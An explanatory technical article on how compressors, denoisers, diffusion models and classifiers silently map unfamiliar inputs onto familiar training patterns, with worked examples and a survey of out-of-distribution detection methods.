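# When learned models silently project unfamiliar inputs onto familiar patterns

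## What does it mean to project an unfamiliar input onto a familiar pattern?

A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples and applies them to new inputs. When an input falls outside what the examples covered, the model may fail obviously, with garbled output or an absurd number. It may also return something that looks ordinary, because it has in effect replaced the unfamiliar input with a familiar one that resembles it. This replacement is called projection, a term from geometry. It does the most harm when it removes information that someone needed.

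### The copiers that changed digits

In August 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel described an early and very plain case in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. Xerox WorkCentre machines were changing the figures on pages they scanned. He had noticed it on a construction plan that gave each room's floor area. In the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next door as 14. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, and the false 8 had the dent in its left side that a 6 lacks. That error came to light only because such tables usually list their figures in ascending order. Kriesel had switched off optical character recognition, the software that turns pictures of letters into text, so the machines were handling the pages only as images.

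The compression caused the fault. The scanners saved pages in JBIG2, an image format that stores scanned text compactly. A JBIG2 encoder can cut a page into small segments, group similar ones, and store a single representative of each group, which it then uses in place of every member. If a 6 is put in a group represented by an 8, it comes out as a crisp 8. JBIG2 encoders can also work losslessly by storing, for each reused symbol, an extra image of how it differs from the original. Kriesel concluded that Xerox seemed to have left out this correction step.

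The scanners' errors did not involve a trained model. Programmers wrote the matching rule, and the stored patterns came from the page itself. Nor is a 6 unusual on an invoice; the rule was too loose about which shapes counted as the same. But the scanners share a form of failure with learned models, in which a stored pattern replaces the input and looks sharp in the output. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar learned method, vector quantization, which derives a limited set of prototypes from data and represents every input by the closest one.

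The errors were so hard to find because the page looked clean. Smudged digits in a bad scan normally send people back to the paper original, but these digits were legible. Xerox engineer Francis Tse pointed out that a message beside the quality setting in the machine's web interface mentioned possible "character substitution errors". But the scanned file did not include that message, which could not have helped anyone find the wrong digit anyway.

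Xerox at first advised customers to keep the factory settings. In a Q&A dated 13 August, Xerox (2013) attributed the risk to "stress documents" with small fonts, stray pixels or a history of repeated scanning, and said copying, printing and traditional fax were unaffected. Kriesel objected that the scanners also swapped small characters that were perfectly readable on paper. By then he had reproduced the fault at the recommended compression level and a finer resolution than Xerox advised. In *Xerox scanning issue fully confirmed, indeed software bug*, he reported that the company had admitted all compression modes could alter numbers. Xerox released the patches listed in its *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013) between 22 August and 10 October. According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old and present in hundreds of thousands of machines.

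A patch can't fix old files, because once an encoder has discarded the differences between symbols, nobody can tell from the file alone which symbols were on the paper. Kriesel recalls in *Conference call with Xerox* that he told Tse Xerox could not prove him wrong if he called a JBIG2 document incorrect, and that Tse agreed.

Trained compressors now make the same sort of error. In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) compressed a photograph with HiFiC, a program whose decoder is a neural network that generates plausible image detail. The number 2264-7668 came back as a clearly legible 2254-7664, and Google's text-recognition software also read the altered digits. At the same file size, the standard JPEG format left the digits hard to read, so people would be less likely to rely on them. HiFiC's decoder fills gaps in the compressed data from its prior, which is what a model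 has learned to expect before it sees an input.

Such errors are common at strong compression. In Hofer and Böhme (2025), *Challenging Cases of Neural Image Compression*, trained labellers compared originals with the output of six compressors and found at least one change of meaning in about half the images at the low quality setting and a fifth at the high one. The rate for photographs in general is probably lower, because the researchers had first removed pictures without people, signs, buildings or similar content. In *When the Codec Hallucinates*, Hofer and Böhme (2026) showed 115 students originals and reconstructions side by side, and the students tended to attribute the altered details to deliberate editing. In one pair, a whole group of people had vanished from a lawn in Paris, and 15% of the students who saw it noticed no difference.

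### Terms

A model's *training distribution* is the range of inputs from which its training examples came, along with how often each kind occurs. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is of a kind that this distribution never or almost never produces. Most models assume that the inputs they receive in use will come from the same distribution as their training inputs, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. The paper's example of violating this assumption is giving a selfie to a food classifier. If the classifier can only output names of dishes, it will label the selfie as one of them.

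An *anomaly* is an input, or part of one, that departs from what counts as normal for the task. Ruff and colleagues define this formally with a probability density *p*⁺(*x*), which is high where normal inputs are common. Anomalies are the points where *p*⁺(*x*) is at or below some small threshold τ. OOD inputs and anomalies overlap a good deal, but an input can be one without being the other. For example, a photograph from a new make of camera may be OOD but normal for the task. A picture of a cracked machine part that was included in the training set by mistake still shows an anomaly, even though the model has already learned to reproduce it.

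Only a tiny share of all possible arrangements of pixels looks like a face or a chest X-ray. Normal examples lie near a thin, curved set within the space of all possible inputs, called the *manifold of normal data*. An image can change in pose or lighting and stay on the manifold, but moving off it soon produces something that no camera would record. Many models exploit this thinness by using an encoder to compress the input into a short internal code, the *latent representation*, and a decoder to build a full-sized output, the *reconstruction*, from that code. Because the code is short, it can represent how normal examples differ from one another but little else.

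*Projection* here means replacing an input with a nearby or similar point that fits the training data. In linear models this is an exact geometric operation, but for other models the word is only an approximation. "Nearby" also needs care, because pixel distance can be a poor guide to meaning. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog can be closer to a cat with similar fur, pixel by pixel, than some cat breeds are to each other.

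The *residual* is the input minus the reconstruction, and its squared length is the usual anomaly score for models of this type. *Pass-through* is the opposite failure to projection, in which the model reproduces an anomaly so well that comparing input with output doesn't reveal it. A *monitor* is a person or program that watches a system's inputs, internal states or outputs for signs of danger. A change is *silent* when it comes with no signal, such as an error message, a drop in stated confidence or a visible flaw.

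### A model that projects onto a line

A two-dimensional example can show both failures. Suppose each input is a pair of readings from two thermometers in the same room, and the two readings agree in every training example. The normal points fill the diagonal from (0,0) to (4,4). Principal component analysis, a standard linear method, finds the line that reconstructs such data with the least squared error, which here is the diagonal.

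The trained model's encoder averages the two coordinates to get the latent representation, *m* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, and its decoder returns the point (*m*, *m*). For the input (3,1), the average is 2, so the output is (2,2) and the residual is (3,1) − (2,2) = (1,−1). The inputs (1,3), (4,0), (0,4) and (2,2) also give (2,2). Someone who sees only the output can't tell which of these five inputs produced it, even though the two thermometers agree only in (2,2).

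For the input (10,10), the average is 10, so the output is (10,10) and the residual is zero. The model has learned a direction, and its calculation doesn't take into account that the training data stopped at 4.

| Input | Output | Residual | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | (2,2) | (0,0) | 0 |
| (3,1) | (2,2) | (1,−1) | 1.4 |
| (10,10) | (10,10) | (0,0) | 8.5 |
| (12,8) | (10,10) | (2,−2) | 8.9 |

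The input (10,10) lies six times as far from the training data as (3,1) does, yet its residual is zero, so a detector that relies on the residual would treat it as perfectly normal. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that the same failure can occur in linear models and some simple neural networks.

Projection hides an anomaly from a monitor that sees only the output, because (2,2) is a good reading, while pass-through hides an anomaly from a monitor that sees only the residual. Each monitor would catch what the other misses, since the residual exposes (3,1) and a range check on the output exposes (10,10). Both would catch (12,8). A monitor that sees both the output and the residual can add them to recover the input exactly, though deciding what a monitor should see in a real system is harder. The scanner files had only the output. The difference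 images of lossless JBIG2 are residuals, and they would have restored every 6.

### Measuring whether a detector works

Most detectors reduce an input to one number and compare it with a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames the decision as a statistical test on a single input, where the default hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution. The detector can fail to flag an anomaly (a *missed detection*) or flag a normal input (a *false alarm*). A stricter threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms. Ruff and colleagues would accept more false alarms in medicine or fraud detection, where a miss has serious consequences, and fewer in the monitoring of large data streams.

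To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, chance gives 50%, and a figure well below 50% means that the detector tends to rank anomalies as more normal than normal inputs.

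The thermometer example shows how a single AUROC can combine very different results. Three normal inputs have small residuals, of length 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, because real instruments never agree exactly. The two anomalies are (3,1), with a residual of length 1.4, and (10,10), with a residual of zero. Pairing each anomaly with each normal input gives six pairs. The anomaly has the larger residual in all three pairs with (3,1) and in none with (10,10), so the AUROC is 50%. A detector that catches every anomaly of one kind and none of another can therefore score the same as random guessing. If the test set had contained only anomalies like (3,1), the AUROC would have been 100%.

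An AUROC therefore depends on which anomalies are chosen, so a careful study tries several sets. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detection methods on eight OOD datasets, which it sorts into near, far, extreme and synthetic.

AUROC can also mislead when anomalies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs, and one input in a thousand is anomalous. Among 100,000 inputs, it will catch 90 of the 100 anomalies and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. AUROC does not reflect this because it does not change with the share of anomalies. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) therefore recommends using the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUROC when anomalies are rare, since it takes into account how many alarms are real.

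The score can be based on the model's uncertainty instead of a residual. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models for the same task, called an *ensemble*, and measure how much they disagree. The reasoning is that training makes the models agree where there are data but allows them to differ elsewhere.

Suppose that three thermometer models, trained on slightly different noisy samples, learn lines with slopes of 0.98, 1 and 1.02. For the normal input (4,4), the outputs of the two outer models are 0.11 apart. For (10,10) they are 0.28 apart, so this disagreement reveals an anomaly that left no residual. For the faulty reading (3,1), the gap is only 0.06, smaller than for the normal input. All three models have learned nearly the same line and project the faulty reading onto nearly the same point, so their agreement doesn't show that the thermometers are working.

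## Why does training to remove noise pull inputs toward the training data?

The thermometer model loses information because it squeezes two readings into one number. A *denoiser*, which takes a noisy input and returns a cleaned version of the same size, doesn't need this bottleneck. Its training task can still lead it to replace an unfamiliar input with a familiar one.

At each training step, engineers take a clean image *x*, add random noise to make *y*, and adjust the network so that its output D(*y*) comes closer to *x*. The noise is usually Gaussian, with each pixel's amount drawn independently from a bell curve with variance σ². Engineers usually measure the error by squared distance. Many clean images could have produced the same *y*, so no single output can match them all. The output with the lowest average squared error is the mean of those images, weighted by their probability given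 *y*.

An image's weight depends on how close it is to *y* and how common it is in the training distribution. An image that never occurs there has weight zero, even if it matches *y* exactly. So given a clean picture of an unfamiliar object, this ideal denoiser returns an average of familiar pictures, because every departure from a familiar picture in training was noise.

### Tweedie's formula

For Gaussian noise, this weighted mean has a compact form:

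D(*y*) = *y* + σ²∇log *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability density of noisy inputs, the training distribution blurred by the noise. ∇ is the gradient, a list of slopes, one per pixel, that together point in the direction where log *p* rises fastest. Researchers call ∇log *p*(*y*) the *score*. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the formula as a nudge of size σ² along the score, so the denoiser moves its input toward places where noisy training data are more common. According to *Tweedie Calculus* (2026), in 1956 the statistician Herbert Robbins credited the formula to Maurice Tweedie.

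The formula follows from differentiating the density *p*(*y*), which adds up, over all clean inputs *x*, the probability of *x* times a bell curve in *y* − *x*. Differentiating the bell curve with respect to *y* multiplies it by (*x* − *y*)/σ², so the gradient of *p*(*y*) is *p*(*y*) times the average of (*x* − *y*)/σ² over the clean inputs that could have produced *y*. That average is (D(*y*) − *y*)/σ². Dividing the gradient by *p*(*y*) gives ∇log *p*(*y*) = (D(*y*) − *y*)/σ², which rearranges to the formula.

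Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved a closely related result for denoising autoencoders, which are trained to remove added noise. As the noise becomes very small, the best possible output approaches *x* + σ²∇log *p*(*x*), where *x* is now the input and *p* the density of the clean data. They also showed that, with little noise, the training error is roughly the ordinary reconstruction error plus σ² times the squared sensitivity of the output to the input. To keep the reconstruction error small, the model must respond to differences between training examples. The sensitivity term penalises every response, so training reduces the model's response to all other differences. The output therefore follows movement of the input along the manifold of normal data and suppresses movement away from it.

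### Shrinking and snapping

How far an input moves depends on the shape of the training distribution. Suppose first that the clean values follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *v*, and that the noise has variance *n*. The noisy values then follow a bell curve with the same mean and variance *v* + *n*, whose score is −(*y* − *m*)/(*v* + *n*). Putting this into Tweedie's formula gives

D(*y*) = *m* + (*y* − *m*) · *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* = *v*/*n*.

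This denoiser shrinks a departure of 10 from the mean to 5 at *r* = 1 and to 9 at *r* = 9. For a given *r*, it shrinks all departures by the same fraction, so a large anomaly is reduced but remains visible in the output. At *r* = 1, for example, a departure of 1,000 becomes 500.

With several dimensions, each direction has its own *r*. Suppose that the thermometer readings centre on (2,2), with variance 2.7 along the diagonal and only 0.01 across it, and that the noise variance is 0.1. The denoiser then keeps 96% of a deviation from the centre along the diagonal and 9% of one across it. It nearly projects the faulty reading (3,1) onto the diagonal, moving it to (2.09, 1.91), but leaves the anomalous reading (10,10) almost unchanged, at about (9.7, 9.7).

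Now suppose instead that the clean value is always +1 or −1, equally often. Given *y*, the value +1 is e^(2*y*/σ²) times as probable as −1, and the weighted mean works out as

D(*y*) = tanh(*y*/σ²),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. At σ² = 0.1, the input 0.3 becomes 0.995 and the input 5 becomes 1. The table compares this with a bell curve that has the same mean of 0 and the same variance of 1, under the same noise.

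| Input | Output if clean values follow a bell curve | Output if clean values are only +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.55 | 1 |

The input 5 lies more than twelve standard deviations of the noise from the nearest clean value, but the output doesn't show this. An uncertainty estimate could make the problem worse. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) shows that an ideal denoiser's sensitivity to its input equals the remaining variance of the clean value divided by σ². That variance is about 0.01 for the input 0.3 and practically zero for the input 5, so a monitor using it would rank 5 as the safer case. The variance measures only uncertainty about whether the clean value was +1 or −1, and doesn't account for the possibility that it was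 neither.

The residual does show that 5 is unfamiliar, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 would hardly ever move a value by 4. But it doesn't show that 0 is unfamiliar, because the denoiser leaves 0 unchanged even though noisy training data are rarer there than anywhere else between −1 and +1. *Representation Learning* (2012) explains that, in general, the score is zero at the low points of the density as well as at its peaks, so a small reconstruction error does not prove that an input is probable.

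The two-value case extends to any finite set of training images. In *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) show that, for any input, the ideal output is a weighted average of the training images, with the largest weights on those that best match the input. As the noise level falls toward zero, the output approaches the nearest training image. An ideal denoiser for a finite set of faces would therefore turn a photograph of a lorry into a face or a blend of faces.

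### Repeating the step in a diffusion model

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from pure noise and denoising it repeatedly, using a denoiser trained at many noise levels. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes a common deterministic method in which each step follows the score a little way and then lowers σ. If a step halves σ, the image moves halfway toward the denoiser's current output.

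The two-value example shows the effect of repeated denoising. The state starts at 0.3 with σ = 1. The noise is so strong that the input carries little information about the sign, so the denoiser returns 0.29 and the state hardly moves. At σ = 0.5 the denoiser returns 0.83, and the state moves to 0.56. At σ = 0.25 it returns 1.00, and the state moves to 0.78. Further halvings bring the state to 1, which is a training point, even though no single early step changed it much.

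The same procedure can start from an existing input. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to a rough painting and then denoises it, which produces a realistic picture that still follows the painting. More noise makes the picture more realistic but less faithful to the painting, because noise hides differences smaller than itself and the denoiser then fills them in from its prior. In the bell-curve case with *v* = 1, adding noise and then denoising shrinks a departure of 10 on average to 9 with noise of variance 1/9, to 5 with variance 1, and to 1 with variance 9. Diffusion purification relies on this effect to remove an attacker's changes.

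*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) reports experiments that added noise to images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then removed it, with results averaged over 100,000 samples. After full noising, the denoised images had no correlation with the originals. At intermediate noise levels, the class of the image changed suddenly while some lower-level features remained. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) puts this change at roughly 60–70% of the full noising time. Near this point, a monitor that compares only simple features such as colour or texture could accept an output that shows a different object.

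### Attractors in associative memory

Physicists and neuroscientists studied a similar pull long before diffusion models. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of units that each take the value +1 or −1. It stores patterns in the connections between units. A connection is positive if its two units mostly agree across the stored patterns and negative if they mostly differ. Each unit then takes the sign of the weighted sum of the other units' values. Each update lowers or preserves a quantity called the energy, so the network settles at a low point of the energy, called an *attractor*. When storage has worked, the attractors are the stored patterns, so a damaged pattern returns to the original, and an entirely new pattern also ends up at an attractor.

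The original Hopfield network holds few memories, about 0.138 per unit according to *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding*, but some later versions can store exponentially many. Ambrogioni (2023), in *In search of dispersed memories*, showed that a diffusion model trained on a finite list of patterns has the same energy as one of these later networks in the limit of low noise. The diffusion model's energy is −σ²log *p*, so lowering the energy raises the probability, and Tweedie's step moves in that direction.

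In this comparison, the noise variance acts like a temperature. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) points out that two stored patterns can merge into one attractor that matches neither. The two-value denoiser does this when applied repeatedly at a fixed noise level. When σ² is below 1, nearly every starting value converges to one of two points, one positive and one negative. These are practically +1 and −1 at σ² = 0.1, but they move toward 0 as the noise grows, reaching about ±0.71 at σ² = 0.8. When σ² is above 1, every starting value converges to 0, which never occurs in the training data.

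Attractors that match no stored pattern are called *spurious states*. Pham and colleagues found them in real diffusion models trained on datasets of increasing size. Models trained on the smallest datasets copied training images. Models trained on medium-sized datasets repeatedly generated certain images that were in no training set. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, although the training shirts had two sleeves or none.

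With still more data, the separate attractors merge into a continuous surface. In a toy example by Pham and colleagues, the training points lie on a circle of radius 1. With infinitely many points and little noise, the energy approaches (*R* − 1)², where *R* is the distance from the centre. A state off the circle moves back onto it, but nothing pulls it along the circle. An unfamiliar input can therefore become a new example that fits the training pattern without matching any remembered example. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) says that the theory applies particularly when diffusion models memorise, so it is a less exact guide to models trained on very large datasets.

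### Trained networks are not ideal denoisers

Tweedie's formula describes the best possible denoiser for the training distribution. A real network approximates it only where training supplied examples. If the clean values are +1 and −1 and σ² = 0.1, fewer than one in 10³⁶ training inputs would be 5 or greater. A network could return 1, 5 or −40 for such an input with no effect on its training error.

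A trained network's actual output depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies created by its architecture and training procedure. Some denoisers contain no additive constants, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If a network of this type has a single input and returns 1 for 1, it must return 5 for 5. It leaves the 5 unchanged, even though the ideal denoiser would project it onto the training data.

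For images, this property can be useful. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) tested its network on noise 3.1 times as strong as any in its training, and the network still recovered edges and repeated structure. Scaling is a plausible explanation, since dividing the whole input by 3.1 brings the noise back into the trained range and makes the picture fainter.

Training covers even less of the space when inputs have many dimensions. Random noise in *d* dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√*d*, so the noisy copies of one training image form a thin shell around it. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim et al., 2025) showed that training effectively supervises a network only inside these shells. A large pretrained model recovered ImageNet training images from their noisy copies at noise levels up to about 80% of the way through the schedule.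 But when the model generated images from pure noise, its intermediate states left the shells within a few steps. Larger models matched the ideal denoiser more closely inside the shells and less closely outside.

Diffusion models seem to produce new images partly because of this freedom to depart from the ideal formula away from their data. In a further experiment, Song and colleagues computed the ideal output for a small set of images and trained networks to match it on noisy versions of those images and many others. As they widened the supervised region, the networks generated more copies of the small set. A noisy picture of an unfamiliar object will usually lie outside the shells too, so the formula alone is not enough to predict what a real network will do with it.

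### What real denoisers keep

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for the biases that fill this gap by training denoisers on between one and 100,000 face images. Networks trained on up to 100 images memorised them, but two networks trained on non-overlapping sets of 100,000 generated nearly identical new faces from the same starting noise. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) notes that such agreement holds across architectures and training procedures. If it also holds for unfamiliar inputs, agreement among an ensemble of denoisers would be poor evidence that an input is normal.

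Near any input, the networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues behaved much like the bell-curve denoiser. They split the image into patterns and multiplied each by its own factor, mostly between 0 and 1. The patterns were waves that ran along the outlines and across the uniform areas of that image. For a pattern of strength *c*, the best factor is *c*²/(*c*² + σ²), which equals the earlier *r*/(1 + *r*) with *r* = *c*²/σ². This suggests that a strong, clean edge can survive even if no training image contained it, while faint irregular detail disappears.

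To compare a trained network with the ideal denoiser, the researchers needed data whose manifold they knew. They generated pictures of a disk that varied only in position, size and the brightness of the disk and background, five numbers in all. At low noise, the ideal denoiser keeps changes in those five directions and removes everything else. The trained network kept those changes but also let through wave patterns along the disk's edge and in the background, and it let through more of them as the noise fell. It therefore projected less completely than the ideal denoiser and left some noise in the picture.

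Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute these models' ability to generate new images to two constraints on convolutional networks. The network computes each output pixel only from nearby input pixels, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the image. The best denoiser under these constraints builds a mosaic of small patches from different training images. For the median image, the formula for this denoiser accounted for about 95% of the variance in trained networks' outputs.

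Nguyen and colleagues extended the theory and tested it on out-of-distribution inputs. They trained a network on small pictures of faces and gave it noisy pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. At high noise, its outputs were very close to those of the patch formula, so it was in effect rebuilding unfamiliar objects from patches of faces. The match weakened at low noise, where the new images lie in regions that training barely covered. On this account, the network projects inputs patch by patch. An unfamiliar arrangement of ordinary edges and surfaces can survive, but a detail that resembles no training patch may not, which is one reason doctors worry about small lesions.

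### When the measurements outweigh the prior

Engineers also use diffusion models to restore images from incomplete or degraded measurements. Tests on images unlike the training data appear to conflict. In *FB-GDM* (2026), a model trained on celebrity faces restored 30 blurred ImageNet photographs without adding anything face-like. In *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026), diffusion methods with a prior learned from the same face dataset often produced false structure resembling their training data when applied to pictures of animals.

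Much of the difference may come from how completely the measurements determine the image. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) hid 70% of the pixels of face images at random, added noise to the rest, and restored the images with a model trained on bedrooms. The early attempts had the straight edges and boxy shapes of a bedroom, but these faded and a face emerged. The restoration's accuracy was 32.8 decibels on a logarithmic scale of pixel error, compared with 33.8 for a similar model trained on faces. When the researchers instead cut a large square hole in a picture of a church, a model trained on faces filled it with something that looked like part of a face.

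Their theory treats the prior as a list of *M* candidate images. If one candidate fits the *m* measurements better than any other by an average margin of at least δ per measurement, the probability of choosing a different candidate is at most *C* · *M* · e^(−δ*m*), where *C* limits how unequally the prior weights the candidates. In the test with scattered pixels, *m* was about 60,000, and the prior hardly mattered. In the test that enlarged a tiny image sixteenfold, *m* was only 768, and the mismatched models failed. Filling a hole is difficult because many candidates agree on every visible pixel and differ only inside the hole, so δ is close to zero.

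The theorem is of limited use for anomalies because it requires every candidate to have a reasonable weight in the prior and doesn't cover images missing from the list. Jia and colleagues offer a second explanation based on the short-range structure that models of bedrooms and faces share. The similarity between pixels falls with distance at almost the same rate in both, and the two curves have a correlation of 0.9987. A bedroom model can therefore use surrounding pixels to fill small gaps in a face, but those pixels don't help it fill in a missing eye.

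Errors were easy to recognise in the stability benchmark's animal pictures because the added structure did not belong there. When the same methods filled a large gap in a human face, they produced coherent, realistic features, so a viewer would have no such clue that the person's real features were different.

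## Can a classifier's features and confidence reveal a new kind of input?

A classifier chooses a label from a fixed list, so if the input belongs to none of the listed classes, every available answer is wrong. We can compare a denoiser's output with its input because both are images, but we can't subtract a label from an image. Any warning has to come from the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer.

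An encoder first turns the input into a list of *features*, *z*, which respond to patterns such as fur or wheels. The last layer then gives each class *k* a score called a *logit*, ℓₖ = *w*ₖ · *z* + *b*ₖ. The weights *w*ₖ set how much each feature counts for or against the class, and the *bias* *b*ₖ is a constant. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

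*p*ₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The largest of these numbers usually serves as the classifier's confidence, but it only compares the listed classes with each other. Suppose a classifier's only classes are "cat" and "dog", and a typical cat gets a logit of 10 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", which gives a confidence of 98%. An aeroplane with logits of 4 and 0 also gets 98%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

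### Scores for detecting new inputs

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helped somewhat but did not deal with fooling images, which are meaningless patterns that a network labels with high confidence. Later scores use the logits before softmax removes their overall level. The table applies three common scores to the cat and the aeroplane.

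| Score | Formula | Typical cat | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | maxₖ *p*ₖ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Maximum logit | maxₖ ℓₖ | 10 | 4 |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ) | −10.02 | −4.02 |

A low maximum logit or a high energy suggests a new kind of input, so both would catch this aeroplane.

Other detectors skip the logits and measure how far the features lie from those of the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the average features μₖ of each class and a matrix Σ that records how features normally vary within a class:

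*d*(*x*) = minₖ (*z* − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μₖ)

The matrix gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training features vary little. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, and 16 if it is 0.5. A *nearest-neighbour* detector stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from the new input's features to the closest of them, so it needs no class averages.

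### When a dog has the features of a cat

All these scores are functions of *z*, so if the encoder gives a new input the same features as a familiar one, every score will be the same too, and no threshold can separate the two inputs. Researchers call this *feature collapse*.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training did not require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, because cats were the only animals in the task and anything that distinguishes an animal from a vehicle was enough to identify them.

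Feature collapse can result from *excessive invariance*, in which large and meaningful changes to an input leave the network's response almost unchanged. Some invariance is useful, because a classifier should still recognize a cat when it moves across the picture or the lighting changes. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks and training data to produce this stability, which makes it harder to use the same predictions to detect that the camera or the lighting has changed.

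The features can also preserve a difference that the last layer discards. Suppose a class has weights of 2 and 0.01 on two features, and its members usually have feature values of 3 and 0. Their logit is 6. A new object with values of 3 and 5 has a logit of 6.05, so its very unusual second feature makes almost no difference. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) calls this attenuation. In its example from one ImageNet class, 40 known images had an average logit of 8.96, and the unknown images that the network most confidently put in the class averaged 8.14. The paper's proposed score multiplies the rescaled top logit by a measure of how closely the features, both before and after weighting, resemble the class average. This score averaged 0.65 for the known images and 0.37 for the unknown ones.

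### Missing familiar features

Attenuation would explain why the maximum logit misses some new objects, but not why it often works well. The *familiarity hypothesis* holds that the maximum logit works mainly because familiar features are missing, and that new ones have little effect. A bus shown to a classifier trained only on dogs, birds and boats activates few of the features that count in favour of any class, so all the logits are low.

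The researchers tested their hypothesis on photographs in which each object's outline was available. They trained a network on eight classes and held out seven others, including buses, cats and sofas. They found which features responded to the object itself by blurring the objects in images of the known classes. They then measured how much each group of features lowered the top logit in 857 images of unfamiliar objects, compared with the average for the predicted class.

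In the image with the lowest top logit, weak responses from features that normally support the class lowered the logit by 6.2 points, while features whose presence counts against the class lowered it by only 0.1. Across all the images, the supporting features accounted for nearly all the variation in the top logit. In another test, on CIFAR-10, images from six known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from four new classes strongly activated about six.

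If the hypothesis is right, a detector of this type should raise a false alarm when something hides part of a familiar object. It should also miss a new object beside a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the usual features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently mistake new categories for the known ones they most resemble. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that detectors consistently miss anomalies made of new features that the encoder captures poorly. It proposes treating whatever the known features don't explain as evidence of novelty, which is close to residual-based detection.

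Researchers disagree about whether new objects produce shorter or longer feature vectors. If new objects activate fewer features, their vectors should be shorter, and in several experiments they were. But PostMax, the most accurate detector in large-scale tests before COSTARR, divides the top logit by the vector's length on the assumption that new objects have longer vectors. Rabinowitz and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the literature. Some known classes have shorter vectors than the unknown images and others have longer ones, so a detector that uses length alone could help on one network and hurt on another.

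### Does confidence rise or fall far from the data?

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a classifier's confidence can approach 100% far from its training data. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network acts as a linear function plus a constant, so the input space divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear rule.

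As an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the fastest-growing logit eventually exceeds the others by an ever larger margin. With two classes and a margin of 0.5α, the confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10, and it approaches 100% as α grows further. The proof covers almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear rules in the final region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only increases the α needed to reach a given confidence.

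The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested noise scaled up and then clipped to the permitted range. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these images. They trained a second network to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to maximize confidence. The table compares the two networks. Each AUROC measures how well a network separates the inputs in that row from CIFAR-10 test images.

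| Input | Ordinary network: mean confidence | AUROC | Noise-trained network: mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | – | 94.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100, other everyday objects | 76.4% | 85.6% | 76.4% | 85.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 85.0% | 26.3% | 98.1% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 82.7% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 3.5% | 11.2% | 99.9% |

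The extra training almost solved the problem for noise and helped greatly with house numbers, but it made no difference for other everyday objects. These objects are the closest to the training classes, and noise provides no examples of how a new animal differs from a familiar one.

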